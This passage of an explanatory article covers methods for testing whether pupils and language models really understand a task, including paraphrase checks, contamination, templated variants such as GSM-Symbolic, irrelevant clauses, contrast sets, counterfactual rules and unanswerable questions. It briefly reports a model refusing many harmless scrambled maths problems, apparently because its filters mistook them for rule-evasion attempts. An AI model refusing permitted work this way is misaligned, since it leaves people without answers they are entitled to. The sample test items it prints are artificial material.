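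Li and colleagues tested four models from 2026 with paraphrases, and the models' average behaviour barely changed. But none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on checked paraphrases of questions that have right answers, so a tester who wants to know how rewording affects such a model will have to run that test.

### People are sensitive to wording too

In an American poll that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, interviewers asked some people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Among those with an opinion, about three quarters would not allow the speeches, but only a little over half would forbid them. Not allowing something is the same as forbidding it, but the different answers don't show that the respondents misunderstood the words. "Forbid" sounds harsher, and people seem to have been reluctant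 to agree to it.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found an even larger effect in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When other participants read that 400 people would die under the safe programme, only 22% chose it. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. The two versions may not be strict paraphrases, because a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. But whatever the cause, people could understand the numbers in both versions and still choose differently depending on the wording.

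These are questions of opinion and preference, on which people may have no settled answer. Wording can also affect how people answer questions that have a right answer. In 1983, Tom Hudson showed young children pictures of birds and worms. Only about a quarter of the kindergarten children could say how many more birds there were than worms. When he asked how many birds would not get a worm if each bird tried to get one, nearly all of them answered correctly. The children could compare the two groups, and their difficulty was mostly with the phrase "how many more", so a tester who used only that phrase would have badly underestimated them.

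Language models have a similar problem with opposites. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions in four ways. Models were especially likely to answer inconsistently when the rewording replaced a word with its antonym. Many models also answered "yes" more often when the question included a phrase that invited agreement.

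*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool would be wise, and all of them leaned towards caution with the original wording. At least 15 still did under each of five rewordings that left the cautious answer unchanged. Three other rewordings reversed the question, so that the opposite answer became the cautious one. Seven models stayed cautious under all three. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B leaned away from caution under all three, which suggests that they had favoured a particular answer rather than a particular course of action.

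A change of answer is therefore a reason to check what else the rewording changed. If the learner fails every version that contains a certain word, the tester can replace that word or ask the learner what it means. If the learner fails when the correct answer switches from "yes" to "no", the learner may just favour one of those answers. Both problems make the learner less reliable, but neither shows that the learner lacks the concept. The case for brittle understanding is stronger when a learner answers 40 to the original item A and 45 to a clear rewording in equally familiar words, and is similarly inconsistent on other items.

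### Learners who have practised the rewordings

The opposite mistake is to assume that a learner understands because it passes. A pupil may have already practised the same question in many wordings, and a language model may have been trained on them. *Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the material a learner studied or was trained on.

In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test questions, and its scores on the original questions rose. The usual filters missed the rephrased questions because they mostly look for matching strings of text. That model is now old and small, but more recent work has found the same weakness.

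In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates*, which they define as training items that would teach a model all it needs to solve a particular test item, even if the wording is quite different. These include paraphrases and more general versions of the same problem. They found duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from programming competitions. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

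To test how much such duplicates help, they wrote new versions of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, and trained Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. It improved just as much on the other half, for which it had seen no duplicates. It did not improve on a different test of detective-style reasoning, which suggests it had learned to do MuSR questions rather than to reason better in general. That evidence is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective test, so a modest improvement might not have shown up.

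In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed in duplicates at the rate they had estimated from Olmo 3's data, about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for each test item. Versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than they did after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model getting worse when trained without duplicates.

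Training on duplicates of test questions does not always raise a model's score, but when it does, the gain can extend beyond that test. Training on paraphrased logic puzzles made little difference to Olmo 3's score on the original puzzles. Training on duplicates of the MBPP problems, however, also raised its score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%, so it may have learned something useful about programming. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also giving a model a related test on which it already scores well above chance. A gain on the main test alone would suggest that the model has only learned that test.

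To solve this problem, a tester has to change the trip itself rather than write more paraphrases. A paraphrase by definition keeps the right answer, so a pupil who remembers that the answer to item A is 40 will be right about every rewording she recognises. A pupil who always uses the harmonic mean will also be right.

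## Changing numbers, names and irrelevant details

A *variant* is an item with some of its content changed, such as its numbers, names or facts. If the speeds in item A change from 30 and 60 km/h to 20 and 60 km/h, the right answer changes from 40 to 30, and a pupil who has only memorised "40" gets it wrong. The variants in this section need the same method as the original and are about as hard, so a learner who understands the original should be able to solve them too.

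### Turning an item into a template

A tester who needs many variants can write a *template*, which is the text of an item with variables in place of its details, together with a rule that calculates the right answer. Here is one for average speed:

*Name* drives *d* kilometres at *a* km/h and then *e* kilometres at *b* km/h. What is *Name*'s average speed for the whole trip?

To use it:

1. Write the rule for the right answer, and check that it gives the known answer for the original details.
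2. Choose a range for each variable and the conditions that the values have to meet.
3. Draw values at random and discard any that break a condition.
4. Solve a sample of the resulting questions by hand.

The easiest way to fill in this template is to draw the two speeds, *a* and *b*, and two whole numbers of hours, *t* and *u*, then calculate the distances, so that the learner never has to deal with awkward fractions of an hour. The question shows only the speeds and distances. The right answer is (*at* + *bu*) ÷ (*t* + *u*), which differs from the midpoint of the speeds by (*b* − *a*)(*u* − *t*) ÷ 2(*t* + *u*). To detect learners who use the midpoint rule, a tester could require a difference of at least 5 km/h.

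| Values drawn | Distances | Right answer | Midpoint | Harmonic mean | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h for 1 h, 70 km/h for 2 h | 40 and 140 km | 60 | 55 | 50.9 | Yes |
| 50 km/h for 2 h, 80 km/h for 2 h | 100 and 160 km | 65 | 65 | 61.5 | No: the midpoint is right |
| 20 km/h for 3 h, 60 km/h for 1 h | 60 and 60 km | 30 | 40 | 30 | No: the harmonic mean is right |
| 37 km/h for 3 h, 71 km/h for 4 h | 111 and 284 km | 56.4 | 54 | 48.6 | No: the arithmetic is much harder |
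| 20 km/h for 3 h, 300 km/h for 1 h | 60 and 300 km | 90 | 160 | 37.5 | No: few cars can go that fast |

The last draw gives a valid problem, but a sensible learner might suspect a misprint. Names and objects need similar care. Changing "Maria" to "Ahmed" is harmless, but changing the car to a boat on a river makes the problem ambiguous, because the speeds could then be relative to the water or to the bank.

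The rule for calculating the right answer can also be faulty. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives a template for an olympiad geometry problem in which the length of a line segment is written as a fraction in its lowest terms, and the answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator. The organisers' program calculates the length as a decimal and then looks for the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. But if the triangle's sides BC, CA and AB are 101, 120 and 30, which meet the template's stated conditions, the true denominator is 3,619,661, so the program would mark a correct solution wrong. The organisers may filter out such triangles in some other way.

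Random draws can also miss the variants that a learner would fail on. *LPDS* (2026) points out that testers have no principled way to find the variants most likely to expose a failure, so they may overestimate how robust a model is. Listing the shortcuts first, as in the table, partly solves this.

### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this kind started from GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that AI developers often used to compare models. Contamination was a risk because the problems were public and popular. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the test questions into templates and drew 50 variants from each, which produced 50 versions of the same 100-question test.

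They kept the numbers close to the original range and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They checked that each template gave the original answer for the original values, and read ten variants of each. After the test, they rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

They tested 25 models, most of them small and available for anyone to download, and showed each model eight worked examples before every question. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models. The last column is for questions that also had an *irrelevant clause*, an added statement that should not affect the answer.

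| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it (Google) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered most models' scores, and the numbers had the larger effect. But the change was negligible for GPT-4o, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. The largest reported drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for Gemma-7b, may be a mistake, because the paper also gives a variant score of 25.6% for a second version of that model, which had scored only 33.0% on the original questions.

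Mirzadeh and colleagues also made some questions harder. One question is about the cost of a 60-minute phone call whose price per minute drops after 10 minutes. The harder versions add a second price drop after 25 minutes, and then a discount on bills above $10. With two such additions, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 88.0% and Gemma2-9b-it's from 79.1% to 41.8%. These drops are poor evidence of brittle understanding, because the new clauses matter to the answer and add steps, and a pupil who understands the original question could easily lose track of them.

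The irrelevant clauses had the largest effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

Giving the models worked examples helped little. In one experiment, the eight examples were variants of the question the model was about to get, without the irrelevant clause. Some weak models improved a lot, but most of the models with reported results did about as badly as before. In another experiment, the examples were different questions that included an irrelevant clause, with solutions that ignored it. Llama3-8B did no better, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

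Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. For the best models, the evidence for this comes almost entirely from adding irrelevant clauses, since new names and numbers hardly affected them.

### Re-examining the new numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) made the first criticism, using the paper as a case study and arguing that several of its results were not statistically significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this is true on the critics' assumptions, but reject the assumption that a model has some probability of getting each question right. They argue that a solver who really understands a simple question should get it right whatever names it contains, apart from rare slips. That is a reasonable standard for robust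 understanding, but a fall in the total score could still be due to luck.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight (anyone can download them). Their analysis allowed for some questions being harder than others, and only eight models showed a significant drop. Testing 20 models makes it more likely that some drops will appear significant by chance. After a correction for this, only one drop remained significant, from 60.0% to 39.7% for Microsoft's small model phi-2.

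A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real. In their results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. But the 19 drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If the variants were slightly harder, all the models would tend to do worse.

Długosz and colleagues found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. After they allowed for number size, the drop in accuracy was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Mirzadeh and colleagues had acknowledged that the numbers were slightly larger but argued that the difference was too small to matter, since models such as Gemma2-9B did sums of that size almost perfectly. That argument doesn't cover phi-2, whose drop was no longer significant when it could write a short program and leave the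 calculation to a computer. It apparently set up the right calculations but made mistakes in doing them.

The causes seem to differ between models. For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from the training data. For both models, the drop stopped being significant once they reworded the worked examples. When they tried to reproduce the Gemma-7b result, they got 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, which adds to the suspicion that the reported 24-point drop was an error. They did not test closed or recent models, or the effect of irrelevant clauses.

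A newer model's accuracy barely changed. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions and their originals. When it reasoned in words, it got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the variants right. It answered only the original correctly in 18 cases and only the variant in five. The GSM-Symbolic questions were already public when Anthropic trained the model, so it may have seen some of them.

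Some of Haiku's remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions or their official answers. In one problem, a flower bed is 111 feet long, with plants 12 inches wide and 1.5 feet between every two. Pat already has 17 plants and must buy the rest at $6 each. The official answer, $342, allows only 1.5 feet for each plant and its gap together. Haiku answered about $162, which allows 2.5 feet. The correct answer is $168, because 45 plants and the 44 gaps between them fill exactly 111 feet, so Pat needs 28 more. Kutakh attributes the failure to the model's understanding of the problem, but also suggests giving such questions to people to see whether the questions are at fault. This kind of flaw does more harm in a template, which can repeat it in every variant.

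### Re-examining the irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions with irrelevant clauses, so a 2026 replication needed new ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 added a clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, and 945 were usable. The replicators gave these to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found almost the same drop in accuracy as in the original study.

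They then used GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant. Only 117 of the 945 clauses, about 12%, passed. On those questions, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The replicators conclude that the models had mostly made a reasonable guess that the extra information was there for a purpose.

| Clause | Verdict |
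|---|---|
| A shop gives 15% off orders of 50 or more (the buyer orders fewer) | Irrelevant |
| Four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls | Irrelevant |
| Officials later counted three of a player's three-point baskets as two-pointers | Ambiguous |
| The items were on sale for €12 each last month | Ambiguous |

The basketball clause was clearly a bad addition, because it could change the total number of points. The audit's rejection of the clause about last month's sale is more doubtful. If a question asks about today's price, a learner who understands the question should ignore an old price. By rejecting such clauses, the audit probably removed some good probes along with the bad ones, which would make the models look more robust than they are.

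Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and accepted 36% of them. The two auditors agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drops were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a real drop of a few points, and the new clauses may have been easier to ignore than the original ones.

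The replication still undermines the strongest reading of the 2024 result, because many of the "wrong" answers may have been sensible responses to unclear questions. But unclear wording does not explain every error. In one of the original questions, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The right total is $291. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which no reasonable reading of the question supports.

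In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) divide language models' internal processing of a word problem into four stages: recognising the type of problem, planning the operations, matching numbers to operations, and calculating. They trace the failures caused by an irrelevant clause to the planning stage. This fits the kiwi answers, which contain an unnecessary subtraction but no arithmetic mistake. But the finding cannot show whether the subtraction was unreasonable, because a solver who sensibly thought the clause mattered would also plan a different calculation.

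Formal logic puzzles avoid much of this ambiguity, because a program can check that an added rule doesn't affect the conclusion. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open-weight models stayed accurate when 32 irrelevant rules were added to a four-step deduction, and several, including the small Qwen3.5-9B, still got everything right with 128. But DeepSeek-R1 14B's accuracy fell to 65% with 64 irrelevant rules. *QMFOL* (2026) reports a drop of 26.39% for Qwen3-32B when 20 distractors were added to a different set of logic tasks. Irrelevant material can therefore mislead a model even when it is unambiguous, but the amount needed varies greatly between models.

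### Scrambled competition problems

Another way to avoid ambiguity is to scramble the text without changing its content. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) applied 13 transformations to problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. They told the models how to undo each transformation, except for one that only added pairs of "not". A program confirmed that all 13 transformations could be reversed exactly.

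| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Substituted words | Put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives |
| Mixed problems | Alternate the words of two problems and ask for the answer to only one |
| Reversed text | Write every word backwards |
| Text in a grid | Write the problem down one column and up the next |

Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Among the open-weight models, it fell by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, a small model from Nvidia. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, mainly because it refused to answer many of the scrambled problems. Golikov and colleagues suggest that its safety filters misclassified these problems as attempts to get round its rules. Refusals are a problem for someone who needs an answer, but they are not evidence that the model fails to understand the mathematics.

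The open-weight models' failures are also hard to interpret. All the models did relatively well with substituted words, and the open-weight ones did worst when they had to reassemble the text from separate letters. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-30B scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. The mathematics was identical, so the difference must come from reading the grid. This kind of reading is unusually difficult for language models because they process text in chunks that are often several letters long.

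Golikov and colleagues call the transformations trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they don't report testing this on people. Even easy decoding takes time, creates chances for mistakes, and uses up space a model has for its answer. On one grid task, Nemotron-7B generated an average of 27,000 tokens and got nothing right. The researchers counted any answer that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens as wrong. A tester who uses scrambled questions should ask the learner to write out the decoded problem first and score that separately from the solution.

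Smaller changes can still lower the strongest models' accuracy on hard problems. Štefánik and colleagues report that rephrasing one olympiad problem cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and that harmless typing errors in another cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They chose these examples to show that their templates can produce failures, so the figures don't measure how often such failures happen.

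### Auditing each change

A tester needs to check each change for ambiguity and added difficulty. Suppose the tester wants to add a clause to item A, in which a car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h and another 60 kilometres at 60 km/h.

| Added clause | Possible answers | Use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The day before, a lorry covered 80 kilometres of the same road at 80 km/h. | 40; a learner who includes the lorry gets 50 | Yes |
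| The driver stopped for an hour between the two parts. | 30 if the trip time includes the stop, 40 if it does not | No |

The lorry clause follows advice in *DAGGER* (2026), which adds numbers about the same kind of thing but attaches them to a different person or situation. The clause doesn't look out of place, so a learner can't dismiss it for that reason. Including it gives a predictable wrong answer, 50, which differs from the midpoint of 45. Not every pair of numbers would work. If the lorry had covered 80 kilometres at 40 km/h, a learner who wrongly included it would still get 40. The tester also has to ask for "the car's average speed", because "its average speed" could now refer to the lorry.

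The clause about the stop is much worse, because average speed over a whole trip normally includes stops. A learner who understands the concept well is likely to answer 30. A tester who accepts only 40 would mark that learner wrong and reward one who ignored the clause without thinking. Adding "not counting the stop" would remove the ambiguity.

A practical audit for any variant has five parts:

1. Solve the variant without looking at the official answer.
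2. Ask two people separately whether any reasonable reading gives a different answer, and discard the variant if either of them finds one.
3. Compare the size of the numbers, the number of steps and the length of the text with those of the original.
4. Give some learners a version with an equally long clause that contains no numbers, to see whether length alone causes trouble.
5. Record refusals, unfinished answers and arithmetic slips separately from wrong methods.

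The second step can be too strict, as the rejected sale price suggests. When the auditors disagree, the tester can put the disputed variants in a separate group and report results for both groups. If the learner fails only on the disputed group, the cause is more likely to be the questions than the learner's understanding. Suppose a learner answers 40 to item A but 50 once the lorry is added, and makes similar mistakes with other added clauses that both auditors accepted. That learner probably has a brittle understanding of which distances and times belong in the calculation.

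## Changing the facts so that the right answer changes

A learner can cope with every paraphrase and irrelevant clause by ignoring most of the question. Suppose a pupil answers 45 whenever she sees the speeds 30 and 60 km/h. She will get item C, the trip with equal times, right in any wording, even with a lorry added. But her answer is stable only because she never checks how far or how long the car travels at each speed.

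A *contrast pair*, two nearly identical items with different right answers, would expose her. For example, the answer to item C is 45, but equal distances make the answer to item A 40. She answers 45 to both, while a pupil who has memorised "40" gives that answer to both. Each gets half marks without noticing the detail that changes the answer, so a tester should give credit for the pair only if both answers are right.

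*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same kind of edit to tell whether a language model is recalling an answer or working it out. Tests that never change the right answer can miss a lot of brittle understanding. *MemoReason* (2026) gave nine models documents with fictitious names and details in place of the real ones. All nine did significantly worse on reasoning questions whose right answers changed, but only three did on questions whose answers stayed the same.

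### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) made this kind of editing a standard method in AI research. Experts, in most cases the people who had built the original test, made small changes to items from ten language benchmarks, usually altering the right answer. They didn't look at any model's answers while editing, so that the new items would not target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes. An item and its edited versions form a *contrast set*.

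The table shows four of the ten benchmarks. The last column gives the share of contrast sets in which the model got every version right, including the original.

| Task | Example of an edit | Original items | Edited items | Every version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | "the premise is promising" → "the premise is perfect", with similar changes throughout | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
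| Which event came first? | "once she was picked" → "before she was picked" | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Answer a question about a passage | "shortest" → "longest" | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? | "demanded talks with local US commanders" → "demanded talks with great urgency" | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Scores fell by 4.6 to 25.7 points across the ten benchmarks. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the benchmarks, and nobody answered items they had edited. Their own scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points, so the edited items in those four were not much harder.

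The last row of the table is the clearest case of a model ignoring the decisive detail. If its successes on the two versions had been independent, it would have got both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It did so only 17.3% of the time, because it tended to attach the phrase to the same word in both versions and so got exactly one right. The drop on the passage questions is harder to interpret because some of those edits added reasoning steps, and the researchers did not test people on them. But the model did worse on edits that reordered events than on edits that added steps, so extra difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

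Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model makes mistakes but can't confirm that it understands, since nobody can write every possible edit. For example, the learner with two formulas, one for equal distances and one for equal times, passes the pair A and C.

Their models are now old, but recent ones can still miss a changed detail when the original question is famous. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and edited each one to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the riddles but 50.7% on the edited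 versions. People did better on the edited versions, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the riddles.

Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. Given the first 40% of each riddle, some models could continue many of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. However, the researchers asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, and no model used its extended reasoning mode. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took most of the edited riddles literally.

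Sometimes a model works out the new answer and then abandons it. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports a rewritten problem whose answer had changed from 20 to −1. The model correctly reached −1, but then wrote that a number of feet can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| equals 20, when it equals 99. It was reasonable to question −1 feet, which is a strange answer, but only memory of the original answer would explain why the model ended up at 20.

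### Altering the rules

A tester can also change a rule that normally holds throughout a task, rather than a single fact. Wu, Qiu and colleagues wrote 11 of these *counterfactual tasks*, as they call them, for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). One was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, so "10" stands for nine. An example from *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) is 27 + 62. In base 9, 7 + 2 makes nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again, so the answer is 100, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it is 89.

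A learner who has only memorised sums will fail in base 9, while one who understands carrying should be able to adapt. GPT-4, the strongest model Wu and colleagues tested, got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9.

The main objection is that changing a rule can make the task harder as well as removing the help of memory. The new rule also conflicts with a habit the learner has practised thousands of times, and the learner may have misread or overlooked it. To test for this last possibility, Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler question whose answer differs under the old and new rules. For base 9, they asked what number comes after a given one. The table shows GPT-4's results when it was told to think step by step.

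| Task | Altered rule | Comprehension check | Score on the check | Ordinary rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | Give the next number | 90.0 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Say what a program will output | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | Do the same for very simple programs | 90.9 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Say whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | Say where those pieces start | 100 | 87.8 | 53.6 |
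| Give the coordinates of objects | North and south swap | Give the new directions | 100 | 98.0 | 71.0 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 always gave the correct starting squares for the knights and bishops, but it could barely use them to judge whether an opening was legal.

The changed task may be harder even if a model scores well on the check. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average. But GPT-4's scores in base 8 suggest that difficulty was not the main problem. When it wasn't told to think step by step, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. The method is the same for both, and base 8 isn't obviously easier, but it is much more common in writing about computers.

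It is harder to tell whether a model fails because the task conflicts with habit or because it lacks understanding. After 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, so it probably had some general grasp of addition. But its score in base 10 was still 99.9%, so it still depended somewhat on the familiar rule. Wu and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest that people might also do worse under time pressure and recover when they have time to revise.

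A tester can control for difficulty by finding an ordinary item that needs the same calculation. Suppose that an hour has 100 minutes:

1. **Comprehension check:** How many minutes are there in half an hour? The answer is 50, and a learner who has ignored the new rule says 30.
2. **Altered item:** A car drives for 50 minutes at 30 km/h and then for one hour at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?
3. **Ordinary item:** With normal hours, a car drives for 30 minutes at 30 km/h and then for one hour at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?

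In an ordinary problem, a car travels at 30 km/h for 30 minutes and then at 60 km/h for an hour. It covers 15 + 60 = 75 kilometres in an hour and a half, so its average speed is 50 km/h. The altered problem says that an hour has 100 minutes, and a second car travels at 30 km/h for 50 minutes and then at 60 km/h for an hour. Fifty minutes is now half an hour, so the average is again 50 km/h. A learner who uses 60-minute hours for the second car gets about 46.4, and one who takes the midpoint of the two speeds gets 45. A learner who knows the new rule and gets the first problem right, but answers 46.4 to the second, understands average speed and has fallen back on the habit of 60-minute hours. If a reminder of the new rule fixes the mistake, it was probably a slip.

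Results from different kinds of "what if" questions are not directly comparable. *Executable Counterfactuals* uses "counterfactual" only for questions in which the solver must first work out a hidden fact from what actually happened and then change something. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it had to work out a hidden fact first.

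### Invented physics

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that current models answered well-defined student physics problems with near-perfect accuracy after experts corrected faulty questions and marking. Correcting one benchmark raised the top score from 61.0% to 87.2%. But the models were trained on many physics textbooks, so researchers have tested them on invented physical laws that the textbooks don't contain.

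Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one invented world, force equals mass times velocity (F = mv) instead of mass times acceleration (F = ma). A steady push therefore moves an object at a steady speed, and the object stops as soon as the push ends. The models did not see this rule. They got 12 everyday observations of the world and had to complete three stages, each in a new conversation that carried over only the previous answer:

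1. Infer a set of rules that explains the observations.
2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Use them to predict what happens in new situations.

To pass, a model had to succeed at all three stages, and its rules had to be well organised, without needless repetition. Each model had five attempts. Claude passed three, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini one, for a total of 6 out of 15. The models were also asked to review their own work in a separate stage, but this did not count towards a pass.

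The score of 6 out of 15 understates how well the models did the physics. GPT-5.5 completed all three stages in every trial and failed three times only because its rules were poorly organised. Without the organisation requirement, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. Fourteen passed the prediction stage. Zhang says that Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its first stages, yet three of those four trials went on to make correct predictions, which would be surprising if the rules had been thoroughly Newtonian. The instructions also banned words such as "mass" and "friction", even in a sentence denying that friction was involved, so the test partly measured how well the models followed instructions.

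The sample is also very small. Three models each repeated the same task five times, and 6 of the 15 trials were passes. Even if the repeats were independent, that result would be compatible with a true pass rate from about 16% to 68%. No people took the test for comparison.

No trial passed in a harder world, where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. All 60 of the models' numerical predictions had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size, most often because the model applied the loss to energy and calculated everything else from that. These errors look like a return to familiar physics, but the invented rule may be part of the cause, because a pendulum's height and width of swing can't both follow it. The height is roughly proportional to the square of the width, so if the width shrinks by 1% a second, the height has to shrink by about 2%.

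In a larger study, *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unusual laws, such as forces that change over time or come from hidden particles. A model places test particles, sees how they move, then submits an explanation and a program that predicts new movements. The strongest of 11 models passed only about half of the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, a split that researchers have also found in models trained on planetary orbits.

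Neither study can use a comprehension check like the one for base 9, because the task is to find the rule. Finding a law is also much harder than applying one, and many people who understand Newton's laws could not have discovered them. Failing to infer F = mv is therefore weaker evidence of brittle understanding than failing to apply it after passing a check.

### Questions that have no answer

A tester can also remove a necessary fact or add an impossible one, so that the right response is to point out the problem. Here are two versions for average speed:

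- **Missing fact:** A car travels at 30 km/h and then at 60 km/h. What is its average speed?
- **Impossible premise:** A car travels 60 kilometres at 30 km/h. How fast must it drive the next 60 kilometres to average 60 km/h for the whole trip?

The first question doesn't give the times or distances. In the second, 120 kilometres at an average of 60 km/h would take two hours, and the car has already used two hours on the first part, so no speed is high enough. The midpoint rule gives 90 km/h, so this item also identifies a shortcut.

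Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four fairly small or old models on unanswerable versions of school mathematics problems. The models recognised missing information 92–95% of the time, but three of them, including o4-mini, OpenAI's small reasoning model from 2025, recognised impossible premises only 7–8% of the time. The fourth, Microsoft's phi4-mini, recognised them 47% of the time, even though it was the weakest on the ordinary problems. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have discouraged objections, but the models noticed missing information under the same instructions. Another weakness is that GPT-4o mini, one of the models tested, also marked the responses.

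The models may detect a gap more easily than a bad premise because a gap stops the calculation. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, tested this idea by adding an unsupported fact to questions that could not be answered from the original problem. One such problem contains no information about money. When the question adds that Jones was born in Ohio and asks for the total in dollars, the model replies that it has no financial information. When the question instead adds that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplies by 14 and answers $42. Four small open-weight models objected 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the added fact in a calculation.

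Answering $42 is not necessarily a mistake, because people often accept what a questioner tells them for the sake of the question, as Madiraju acknowledges. If the learner is supposed to use only the original text, the tester has to say so in the instructions. An impossible premise is a better test because accepting it leads to a contradiction.

Responses to a missing fact can also differ in how much they reveal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts them into five types, and the table shows these types for the first average-speed question.

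| Type | Response |
|---|---|
| Silent invention | 45 km/h |
| Stated assumption | 45 km/h, assuming that both parts take the same time |
| Abstention | There is not enough information |
| Conditional answer | 45 km/h for equal times, 40 km/h for equal distances |
| Asking | How long did the car travel at each speed? |

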